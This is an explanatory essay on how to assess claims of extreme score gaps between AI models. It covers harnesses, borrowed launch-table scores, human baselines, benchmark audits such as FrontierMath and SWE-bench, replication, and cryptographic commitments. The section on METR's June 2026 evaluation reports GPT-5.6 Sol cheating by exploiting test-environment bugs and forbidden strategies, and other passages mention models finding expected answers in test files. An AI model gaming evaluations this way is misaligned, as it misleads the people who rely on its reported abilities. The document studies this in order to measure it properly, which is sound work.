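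If the foundation made the notes permanent in August, Astra had an advantage over Sol. But the new wording may just describe the same software more loosely. In its announcement of 3 September, which *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces, the foundation calls only the adapter new. That makes a large change to the standard harness less likely, but doesn't rule out a small one. The foundation publishes the code, so a programmer could settle the question by comparing the July and September versions.

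The budgets are a more definite concern. ARC Prize limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but all six of Astra's runs in the standard harness cost $26,000 to $50,000. In June, after Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit, the foundation announced that it would enforce a maximum cost per game, and it marks unfinished tasks as failures. If such a limit cut Sol's games short in July and the foundation waived it for Astra in September, some of the 55 points came from Astra's larger budget. The effect may be small, since Astra's best run in the standard harness was also its cheapest.

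### One neutral harness, or each model's own

The foundation favors a neutral harness because a shared minimal interface lets readers compare companies' models directly. It also argues that a harness can contain human ingenuity. Before launch, it had researchers build harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. According to the launch paper, the model could read the games, but the benefit of an engineered harness did not carry over reliably to new ones. The foundation also holds that a truly general AI shouldn't need outside help to approach a new task.

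The Duke experiment is a good reason to exclude harnesses built for these games, but it has little bearing on whether to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI offers to every customer for any task.

OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, and do so in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A test that removes that reasoning therefore measures a set-up that few customers will use. OpenAI recommends comparing models using tests with these settings turned on. It has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells the interface that includes them, but the tripled score supports its main point.

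Two other facts count in OpenAI's favour. The prompt that the foundation replaced in June was the same for every model but still put GPT and Gemini models at a disadvantage, so an identical set-up isn't always neutral. The foundation's policy is also to test people and AI systems the same way as far as possible, but the human players could remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next.

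Provider settings also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves, and each company's software works differently, so a gap between two models run with provider settings partly reflects differences in the companies' engineering. On ARC-AGI-3, scores with provider settings are also too close to 100% to separate the leaders. Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points in the standard harness but by 0.3 points with provider settings, so the choice of harness determines whether there is an extreme gap between them. The choice can also change which model comes first. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but loses by 2 points with provider settings.

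François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks and co-founded the foundation, took a position between the two in his reply to OpenAI, which The Decoder quotes. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He grants that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The foundation's policy since September of publishing two scores is consistent with his position.

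The standard harness measures how well a model handles an unfamiliar game when it must decide for itself what to write down. This is useful to researchers who want to compare models with as little company software as possible. The adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory its maker designed for it, which is closer to what customers will get. An announcement can use either score, provided the rival's score comes from the same kind of test.

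### Launch tables with borrowed scores

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the first days of September 2026, and their announcements included tables of rivals' scores. Marie found that many of these scores came from other companies' announcements or from public leaderboards. Google, for example, used Anthropic's figure of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Meta's table lists Opus 5 at 68.3% on the same test.

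The discrepancy is much larger on AutomationBench. Opus 5 scores 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6% in Anthropic's table, while they score 50.3% and 46.7% in Meta's. Opus 5 leads by only 7 points in the first table and 4 in the second. Someone who took Opus 5's score from Meta and Sol's from Anthropic would find a lead of 31 points, or 2.6-fold. The reverse combination would put Sol ahead by 20 points. Marie suggests that the companies used different versions of the benchmark, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

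Marie doesn't object to borrowing a score when the source is clear and the test was the same. Borrowing can even be fairer than rerunning a rival's model with unfamiliar settings. A reader's simplest precaution is to check that both scores come from the same tester and the same version of the test, and to treat a gap between scores from different tables as unmeasured.

### What a human baseline must specify

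Developers also compare models with people, and "human level" can mean very different things on the same test. The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person may still fail many of the games.

The baseline in the scoring formula is stricter in another way. It is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, so those who gave up don't affect it. Suppose ten people try a game with one level. Four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and six give up. With an even number of finishers, the foundation takes the slower of the middle two, which makes the baseline 40. Ignoring extra credit for speed, the three fastest people score 100%. The slowest finisher scores (40/60)², or 44%, and the other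 six score zero. The average across all ten people is 34%, although matching the human baseline earns 100%.

OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. A model that scored 60% would therefore be well above the average tester but well below the human baseline, and a developer could truthfully announce either comparison. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. This result is strong because it compares Astra with people who succeeded.

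A human baseline must also specify who took part and under what conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* does this in unusual detail. The 486 participants had no special training and saw each game for the first time. They worked in 90-minute sessions, with at most 30 minutes per game, and received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation excluded people who rushed through the games, which probably made the remaining group look somewhat better than the general public.

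Tools need to match as well. The foundation also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the foundation attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together and doesn't compare them with the human baseline.

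## Whether the score was marked correctly and earned as intended

Even if models A and B answered the same 25 items with the same tools and time, their marks of 21 and 3 could be wrong in three ways. An answer key or a test program may reject right answers or accept wrong ones. The tester may mark an item wrong because of a technical failure, such as a timeout, a refusal or a reply that the grader can't read. And a model may gain marks without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in the test's own files.

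### Which way each fault moves a score

Let p be the share of items that a model would get right with perfect marking and no technical trouble.

| Fault | Resulting score | Effect on a gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| The key or tests reject every right answer on a share e of the items | (1 − e)p | If it affects both models equally, the gap in points shrinks and the ratio stays the same |
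| A share f of the attempts fail for technical reasons | (1 − f)p | The gap widens if only the weaker model is affected |
| The model gains marks on a share c of the items it can't solve | p + (1 − p)c | The gap widens if only the leader is affected |

For example, if two models answer 90% and 45% of the questions correctly, but correct answers are marked wrong on 40% of the questions, the models will score 54% and 27%. The leader still has twice the score, but its lead has fallen from 45 points to 27, and no model can score above 60%.

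In the invented example, B could be as good as A only if technical failures had spoiled about 21 of its 25 attempts. A formatting problem could easily do that, because the same mistake affects every reply, but random network errors are unlikely to. A might be no better than B if the test environment had exposed most of the answers, which would raise A's score just as memorising them would.

A near-zero score therefore needs as much scrutiny as a near-perfect one, since a single cause can produce either. The low score usually gets less scrutiny because sceptics will examine A's 21 successes, while a developer who announces that a rival solved only 3 items has little reason to find out why it failed the other 22.

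### The audit of FrontierMath

In an early check of FrontierMath, Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random subsample of the problems a second time, and they found errors in about one in 20. It put the error rate for the original release at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong answers and faulty marking programs.

In 2026 the organisation checked the whole set with the help of AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced on 11 May that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the counts:

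| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final rate was six to eight times the earlier estimates, even though expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before release. Errors are easy to miss in a problem that takes a specialist hours to solve.

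The type of error determines how a tester can repair the scores. Epoch AI had already fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. The marking program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI re-marked the stored answers, and five runs of OpenAI models gained a mark. The other problem had an error in the question, so the models needed to answer a corrected version. Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10% on the tier, and two of those runs solved it. Weaker models were not rerun, although one problem is worth only about two points.

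### Did GPT-5.5 really rise from 35% to 73%?

According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), Epoch AI reported that all scores rose on the corrected version and the rankings stayed similar. backlist's digest of Epoch AI's posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, gives the same account. The first formula predicts this result if the errors mostly rejected right answers and affected all models about equally.

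Digital Applied, a marketing and technology agency, also reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%. It attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. The 72.5% figure comes from LM Council, a secondary leaderboard, and has a margin of 7.1 points.

The problem counts allow a rough check of these percentages. The old private set had 48 problems, and 35.4% is 17 of them. The new set has 41, but 72.5% is 29 out of 40, so one attempt probably went unscored. The margin of error matches one standard error for 40 problems.

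The corrections can explain GPT-5.5's whole rise from 17 to 29 only if it first failed all 19 faulty problems (the seven later removed and the twelve later corrected) and then solved all twelve corrected ones. More likely, some of the rise came from luck or different settings in the new run.

A large rise is consistent with the report that scores rose across the board, but its exact size depends on a secondary leaderboard, and its cause is less certain than Digital Applied suggests. The agency warns, though, that the two figures come from different times and that the change is only a rough guide.

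### Tests that reject working code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the tests that mark a model's code on this benchmark, which the company released in 2024. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

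The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 didn't pass reliably. Tests that reject working code make models fail, so these tasks include an unusually large share of faulty ones. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Few of those can have tests that reject working code, because o3 passed them reliably, but some may have tests that accept incomplete repairs.

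If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, so a score close to 100% would be a warning sign. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI had already seen a smaller warning sign when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. The tests required that detail, but the task description didn't mention it.

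OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken, while human engineers classed 249 that way. These are 27% and 34% of the full public set, so they are comparable with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified but not with the 59.4%.

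The best pass rate on those tasks was 80.3%. By the engineers' count, only 66% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may have been lucky guesses or memorised solutions. Others probably came from tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

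### How common such faults are

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, read each task's instructions, test environment and marking rules. It reported major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

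Some of these reports were false alarms. Human reviewers checked 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, the agent would have correctly found a major fault in about 19% of all the tasks. On one coding benchmark, a version of the agent that could read records of earlier test runs missed 7 of 21 problems that the benchmark's maintainers had decided to fix.

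The rates ranged from 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding to 42% in medicine and safety. When Wang and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, average scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9% and some models changed rank. Readers should therefore expect a noticeable share of faulty items in an unpublished benchmark that nobody has audited, and a score of 95% or more is surprising in itself.

### A grader that created a 20-point gap

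Faulty marking can also create a gap between equally good models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six physics benchmarks. On one of them, PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5%. After the physicists removed faulty questions and switched to a better grader, both scored about 90%.

The original grader was a program that compared the form of two formulas. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. Sol answered P/(3√6), while the key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the program gave Sol no marks. Of the 56 failures the physicists reviewed on this benchmark, 40 were right answers that the grader had rejected, and only three were real mistakes by the model.

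On other benchmarks, better marking made the gap wider:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol, before and after | Sol's lead, before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 46.5%, 89.9% | 26.5%, 90.2% | −20.0, 0.3 |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 41.0%, 64.9% | 47.3%, 78.7% | 6.3, 13.8 |
| CritPt | 17.7%, 54.6% | 32.3%, 87.5% | 14.6, 32.9 |

On CritPt, Sol's lead more than doubled in points, while the ratio between the scores fell from 1.8 to 1.6. The first formula predicts a wider gap in points once faulty answer keys no longer lower both scores. Part of Sol's lead in the last two rows may come from tools, which Sol could use in the corrected tests and Gemini could not.

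The choice of questions to review also favoured Sol. On four of the six benchmarks, including PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and removed the faulty ones. Faulty questions that only Gemini had failed stayed in. This bias can't explain why Gemini's lead on PHYBench disappeared, because the physicists removed only 13 of the 100 questions there. But it makes small leads for Sol in the corrected results unreliable.

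### When the model is right and the key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from working physicists. It asks for numerical answers wherever possible, so that marking does not depend on how a model writes a formula or on another AI's judgement. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Two open models solved 27 and 21.

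Astra's score was lower at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. The team then consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems. In each case, the physicists found a subtle error in their own solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

Such reversals become more common as models improve. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and a model is right on 98% of the items. In 100 items, the model will disagree with about five wrong keys and make about two mistakes where the key is right, so roughly 70% of its apparent failures are errors in the key. For a model that is right on only 30% of the items, the share is about 7%. A tester who assumes that the key is right will therefore misjudge the largest share of failures for the strongest model, which makes extreme leads look smaller than they are.

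But checking only the leader's failures can't reveal an error in the answer key that the leader's answer happens to match. Chandra and colleagues reduce this risk by publishing all 50 problems, so other physicists can look for further errors. They also warn that each model took the full test only once, so Astra's three-problem lead over Opus could be luck. Its 22-problem lead over the better of the two open models is too large to be luck.

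### Technical failures that count as zero

One of Opus's four failures on TheoPhysEval was technical. It repeatedly reached the maximum reply length and never gave a valid answer, although it solved the same problem in a second test without web access. Here, this changed the score by only 2 points.

The effect was potentially much larger when Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025. Network errors and timeouts interrupted 8 of the 48 attempts. Epoch AI marked these as they were, and an unfinished attempt usually counts as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem (2%). Google's Gemini 3 Pro later solved nine problems on the same tier (19%), with three attempts lost to errors.

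On these figures, Gemini solved nine times as many problems as Grok. Grok would also have had nine if it had solved all eight of the interrupted problems, but that is very unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40. Leaving out the interrupted attempts raises its score only to 2.5%, so technical failures did not cause most of the gap. The comparison was also flawed because Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold between the two tests.

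Leaving out failed attempts isn't always fair either. Timeouts tend to affect long attempts at hard problems, so removing them can leave an easier test. Epoch AI handled this better with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose hosting company had a very high error rate, by drawing 100 problems at random and retrying each one until the model completed it. The smaller sample made the score less precise but did not bias it. Rerunning a test later can also fix a result. In one early test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of 290 attempts failed for technical reasons, but a later run had no such failures.

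Refusals are different, because a model that declines a question will often decline it again. A customer who needs an answer will count a refusal as a failure, but a researcher measuring ability learns nothing from it. A report should therefore count refusals separately. If 10 of model B's 22 failures were refusals, B solved 3 of the 15 items it attempted, or 20%. If it had attempted all 25 items, it could have scored anywhere from 12% to 52%, so A's lead could have been as small as 32 points.

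### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

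METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model is expected to complete half of the time. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, and the model may finish much faster than the person. To find the horizon, evaluators test a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

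P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2. With a horizon of 8 hours and β = 1, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon estimate becomes unstable when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because the fitted curve then falls to 50% at a length longer than any tested. Suppose a model completes 8 of 10 four-hour tasks and 5 of 10 sixteen-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. If two more of the sixteen-hour attempts count as successes, the horizon rises to about 141 hours.

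METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both are based on the same attempts by the same model. Comparing Sol's horizon under one marking rule with a rival's under another could therefore produce an extreme gap caused only by the difference in rules.

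None of the rules gives a clearly correct answer. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Exclusion also favours a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if Sol cheated in ways METR did not detect.

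METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities, and says anything above 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. METR also notes in the report, which OpenAI reviewed before publication, that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore get different scores for the same model even if they treated cheating the same way.

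### Records that expose these faults

Item-level results show which items each model passed and failed. A publisher can release them for a private benchmark by numbering the items and withholding the questions. If the strongest models all fail an item that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. Readers can also use these results to recalculate the scores when someone finds a fault. Ansari and colleagues could not separate grading errors from other faults in CritPt's original scores because Artificial Analysis does not report the mark for each question.

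Ganhotra makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which published the results of its two coding audits but not a list of the faulty tasks. He argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on the part of the benchmark that reviewers consider sound. He would apply the same standard to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it announced a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without explaining what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

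Sample transcripts can show whether a model did the work, if the publisher doesn't choose them. If 4 of A's 21 successes were unearned, ten transcripts drawn at random from those successes would include at least one unearned success about 94% of the time, while ten picked by the developer might include none. Transcripts of B's failures are just as useful, because a formatting problem will usually be obvious in the first few.

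The result should come with separate counts of refusals, timeouts, cut-off replies and unreadable answers for each model, along with the number of retries. A reader can use these counts to work out the highest and lowest scores the weaker model could have had.

Finally, the report should state its rule for scoring disputed attempts. The tester should set that rule before seeing the results and apply it to every model. If the choice of rule greatly changes the score, the report should give the score under each reasonable alternative, as METR did. Suppose reviewers suspect cheating in 6 of A's 21 successes. A would score 60% if these counted as failures, 79% if the tester excluded them and 84% if they counted as successes. All three scores are far above B's 12%, so the dispute would change the size of the gap but not which model is ahead.

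## Whether anyone else can repeat or check the result

Even if a developer published every count and transcript mentioned so far, readers would still be relying on the developer for all of them. A check by an outsider removes some of that reliance, but how much depends on whether the outsider reviews the original records, reruns the same test or writes a new one.

### Records, reruns and new items

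| What the outsider does | What it requires | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes over the original records | The mark for every item, the answers and the transcripts | Arithmetic slips, dropped items, wrong marks, visible cheating | Invented or missing records, runs that nobody reported |
| Reruns the same items on the same models | The items, the harness, the settings and access to both models | A lucky run, a badly configured rival, a model that differs from the one named | Hand-picked items, wrong answer keys, memorised answers |
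| Tests the same models on new items of the same kind | Access to both models and an account of how the original items came about | Hand-picked items, memorised answers, a lead that holds only on the original questions | The reason for any difference between the two results |

A rerun repeats any fault built into the test, so a successful one doesn't prove that the result is valid. IQuest-Coder, the small coding model that beat larger rivals on SWE-bench, would probably have got its inflated score again in the same environment, because the later fixes would still have been there to read. A rerun on the same 25 hand-picked items would also repeat the effect of that selection.

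New items can expose both problems, but if the gap shrinks, the cause is uncertain. The original items may have favoured one model, the new ones may be easier or harder, or chance may have moved either score.

### How close the second result should come

Even a perfect repeat will rarely give the same number. The gap of 72 points between models A and B has a standard error of 9.8 points if the two samples are separate, and a repeat on 25 new items has roughly the same error. The difference between the original and repeated gaps therefore has a standard error of √2 × 9.8, or about 14 points, so 95% of such repeats will give a gap within about 27 points of the original.

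A second test that finds a gap of 50 points is compatible with the first, but a gap of 20 points would need an explanation other than luck. A rerun on the original 25 items should come closer to the first result than a test on new items would, because the choice of items no longer varies.

### Self-reported scores on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI has compared developers' own scores with independent ones on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each developer, it used the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself.

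| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
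| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by its own standard error. Llama 4 Maverick's difference of 2.8 points was exactly one standard error, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 32% of the time. No model showed a clearer discrepancy, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also found no sign that developers were raising their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

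This test is lenient because Epoch AI's standard errors are about as large as the choice of 198 questions would produce, even though Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198. The comparison could therefore miss any exaggeration below about 4 to 6 points. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. (This excludes Mistral, which had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed.) If the errors were pure chance, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in sixteen, so developers may have selected results slightly in their favour, but this is far from proven.

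The largest difference in the table is under 3 points, so none of this could matter to an extreme gap. But the agreement between scores may not carry over to other tests. GPQA-Diamond is public, multiple-choice and cheap to run, so a company that invented a score would risk exposure as soon as anyone ran the model. If a model had memorised the answers, the company's score and the independent one would both rise and still agree. On FrontierMath, where the items were private and the settings differed, OpenAI's figure for o3 was two and a half times Epoch AI's. Meta's GPQA score for Maverick looked honest, yet Meta entered a different version of the model on Chatbot Arena.

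The comparison is good evidence that major developers don't make up scores on tests that everyone can run. It is much weaker evidence about a test that only the developer can run, and no evidence about an anonymous account.

### Why honest repeats disagree

Two careful testers can get different scores for the same model, though the difference is usually small on plain question-and-answer tests. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on a 198-question test.

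Differences between test setups grow when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. The connection to the model can also affect the score. On tau-bench, where a model deals with simulated customers, the Chinese company MiniMax found a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common format that OpenAI introduced.

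With open models, the company that hosts the model can affect the score more than anything else. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy, returned empty or cut-off replies, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. On one service, the setting for reasoning effort never reached gpt-oss, so "low", "medium" and "high" gave the same performance. Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers in this test to show how much they lower scores. In its regular evaluations, it tries to eliminate them before publishing a score.

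Almost all these faults lower a score. If an outsider reruns the invented test and model A gets 50% instead of 84%, the outsider's set-up may well be the cause. If model B gets 40% instead of 12%, the developer probably ran B badly, because a faulty connection can't give a model abilities it lacks. So a repeat that reaches the announced score is stronger evidence than one that falls short.

Epoch AI found that hosts served a new model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than an established one. This matters because claims of extreme gaps tend to appear in the week of a release. Serving problems are also harder to detect when the benchmark is private. The developer's own service is the natural reference for how a model should perform, but an evaluator may avoid it to keep the questions from leaking.

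Testers often find such bugs by trying to match a known score. This is sensible, but a tester who stops looking once the numbers agree will get a match more often than the evidence warrants. Testers can avoid this by finalizing the set-up on one benchmark and then running it, unchanged, on another.

### A secret model and the 2025 Olympiad

When outsiders can't run a model, they may still be able to check what it produced. In July 2025 two companies announced results on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad from models that the public could not use. On 19 July OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. OpenAI published the proofs, which three former Olympiad medallists had marked for the company. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini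 with Deep Think. The Olympiad's own coordinators had marked its solutions by the criteria they used for students.

The best model that MathArena could test on the same problems scored below 40%, so both companies were reporting a lead of more than 40 points over anything the public could use. The evidence that the answers were right is excellent in both cases. OpenAI chose its own judges, but this hardly matters because any mathematician can read the proofs. Google's answers were officially marked, so readers don't need to check them themselves.

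Both companies said that their systems had produced the proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits of four and a half hours per session. Nobody outside the companies could confirm this, or find out how many attempts each system made at once and how it chose between them. A published proof would look the same if a company's mathematicians had picked it out of a hundred attempts as the only sound one. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said that the organisers could not validate the methods, including the amount of computation and whether any human had been involved.

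The gap in what the companies' systems could produce was therefore real, but it was unverified as a comparison of models under equal conditions. That level of performance also took time to reach customers. The version of Deep Think that Google released to subscribers in August was faster, but performed at bronze level on the same problems in Google's own test.

Proofs suit this kind of check because reading a proof is much easier than finding one. Code that has to pass a public set of tests has the same advantage, as do the edits that Cognition published for Devin. A score of 84% on private multiple-choice questions lacks this advantage, because a list of letters could have come from any source. An outsider can instead write new questions, send them to the developer and ask for answers within minutes. This tests the ability directly, although a hidden team with better tools could still be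 helping. Otherwise readers have to wait for the release, and the released model may not be the one that was tested, as happened with o3.

### Secret items

A developer that wants to keep its test items private can give them to an outside evaluator, who draws a fresh sample from the 300 items and runs both models on it. This reveals the most, because the evaluator sees the questions, the answer key and the transcripts. Readers then rely on the evaluator's competence and independence instead of the developer's.

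Publishing a sample of the items is easier. Readers can judge whether the questions are clear and varied and whether the answer key is correct, and they can run any available model on them. Random selection matters as much here as it does for transcripts. If 30 of the 300 items are faulty, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The published items can no longer be used as secret test questions.

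A cryptographic commitment lets a tester prove later that it has not changed the items, without showing them now. It relies on a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct two files with the same one. The procedure has five steps:

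1. The tester puts the items, the answer key, the marking rule and the list of models into one file and adds a long random string.
2. The tester computes the file's fingerprint.
3. Before running the test, the tester publishes the fingerprint somewhere that records the date reliably.
4. The tester runs the models and announces the scores.
5. Later, the tester releases the file or shows it to an auditor, who computes the fingerprint again and compares.

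The random string prevents people from working out an answer by guessing. For example, answers on the AIME, the school contest from the section on sample size, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a tester published the fingerprint of one answer without a random string, anyone could compute all 1,000 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

A tester can also commit to each item separately. It computes a fingerprint for each of the 300 items, combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until one is left, which it publishes. To reveal one item later while keeping the other 299 secret, it releases that item, its random string and at most nine other fingerprints, from which anyone can recompute the published one.

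A commitment shows only that the file existed on a certain date and has not changed since. The items may still be badly written or have wrong answers in the key, and the developer of model A may have had a copy all along. The tester could have run both models beforehand and committed only to the 25 items that gave the desired result, or could publish fingerprints of 20 different sets and reveal only the one with the most favorable result. A commitment to the questions also doesn't prove who or what answered them.

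To prevent hand-picking, the tester can also commit to all 300 items and to a rule that turns a future public random number, such as a lottery result, into a choice of 25. Then even a tester who already knows every score can't steer the draw. If two models each solve 150 of the 300, the gap between them on a random 25 would have a standard error of 14 points, so a gap of 72 would be five standard errors from zero. But if the tester wrote all 300 items to suit model A, a fair draw will favour A too.

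A lab can also commit to its answers before publishing them. Contestants sat the 2025 Olympiad on 15 and 16 July, and people were discussing solutions online before OpenAI published its proofs on the 19th. If OpenAI had released a cryptographic hash of the proofs on the evening of the 16th, it could have shown that they were finished by then, though not that a model had written them unaided.

### A sealed run

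If the developer won't release the model and the evaluator won't release the items, they can run the test on a processor that keeps programs in encrypted memory, which even the owner of the machine can't read. They first agree on the program that will run the test. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted items. The processor signs a certificate containing the program's fingerprint and releases only the agreed output, such as the score.

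The certificate shows that this program ran on this hardware, but not that the model inside is the one customers will get, unless the developer has also committed to a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Both sides must also trust the maker of the processor and hope that nobody has found a way into the sealed memory. If the environment releases only the score, nobody can read the transcripts, so nobody would notice if a model got full marks by finding the answer key in the test files. A better design lets an auditor read a random sample of transcripts inside the environment.

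The ARC Prize competition uses a simpler version of the idea. Teams submit their systems to Kaggle, a data-science contest platform, which runs them on hidden tasks without internet access. This works because the teams hand over the whole system, which the companies with the strongest models don't do.

### Who paid, who chose, who could edit and who could stop it

All these methods involve an evaluator, and an evaluator's confirmation adds little to the developer's claim unless the evaluator is free to disagree. Readers can judge that freedom by asking who paid for the evaluation, who chose the test, who could edit the report and who could stop its publication.

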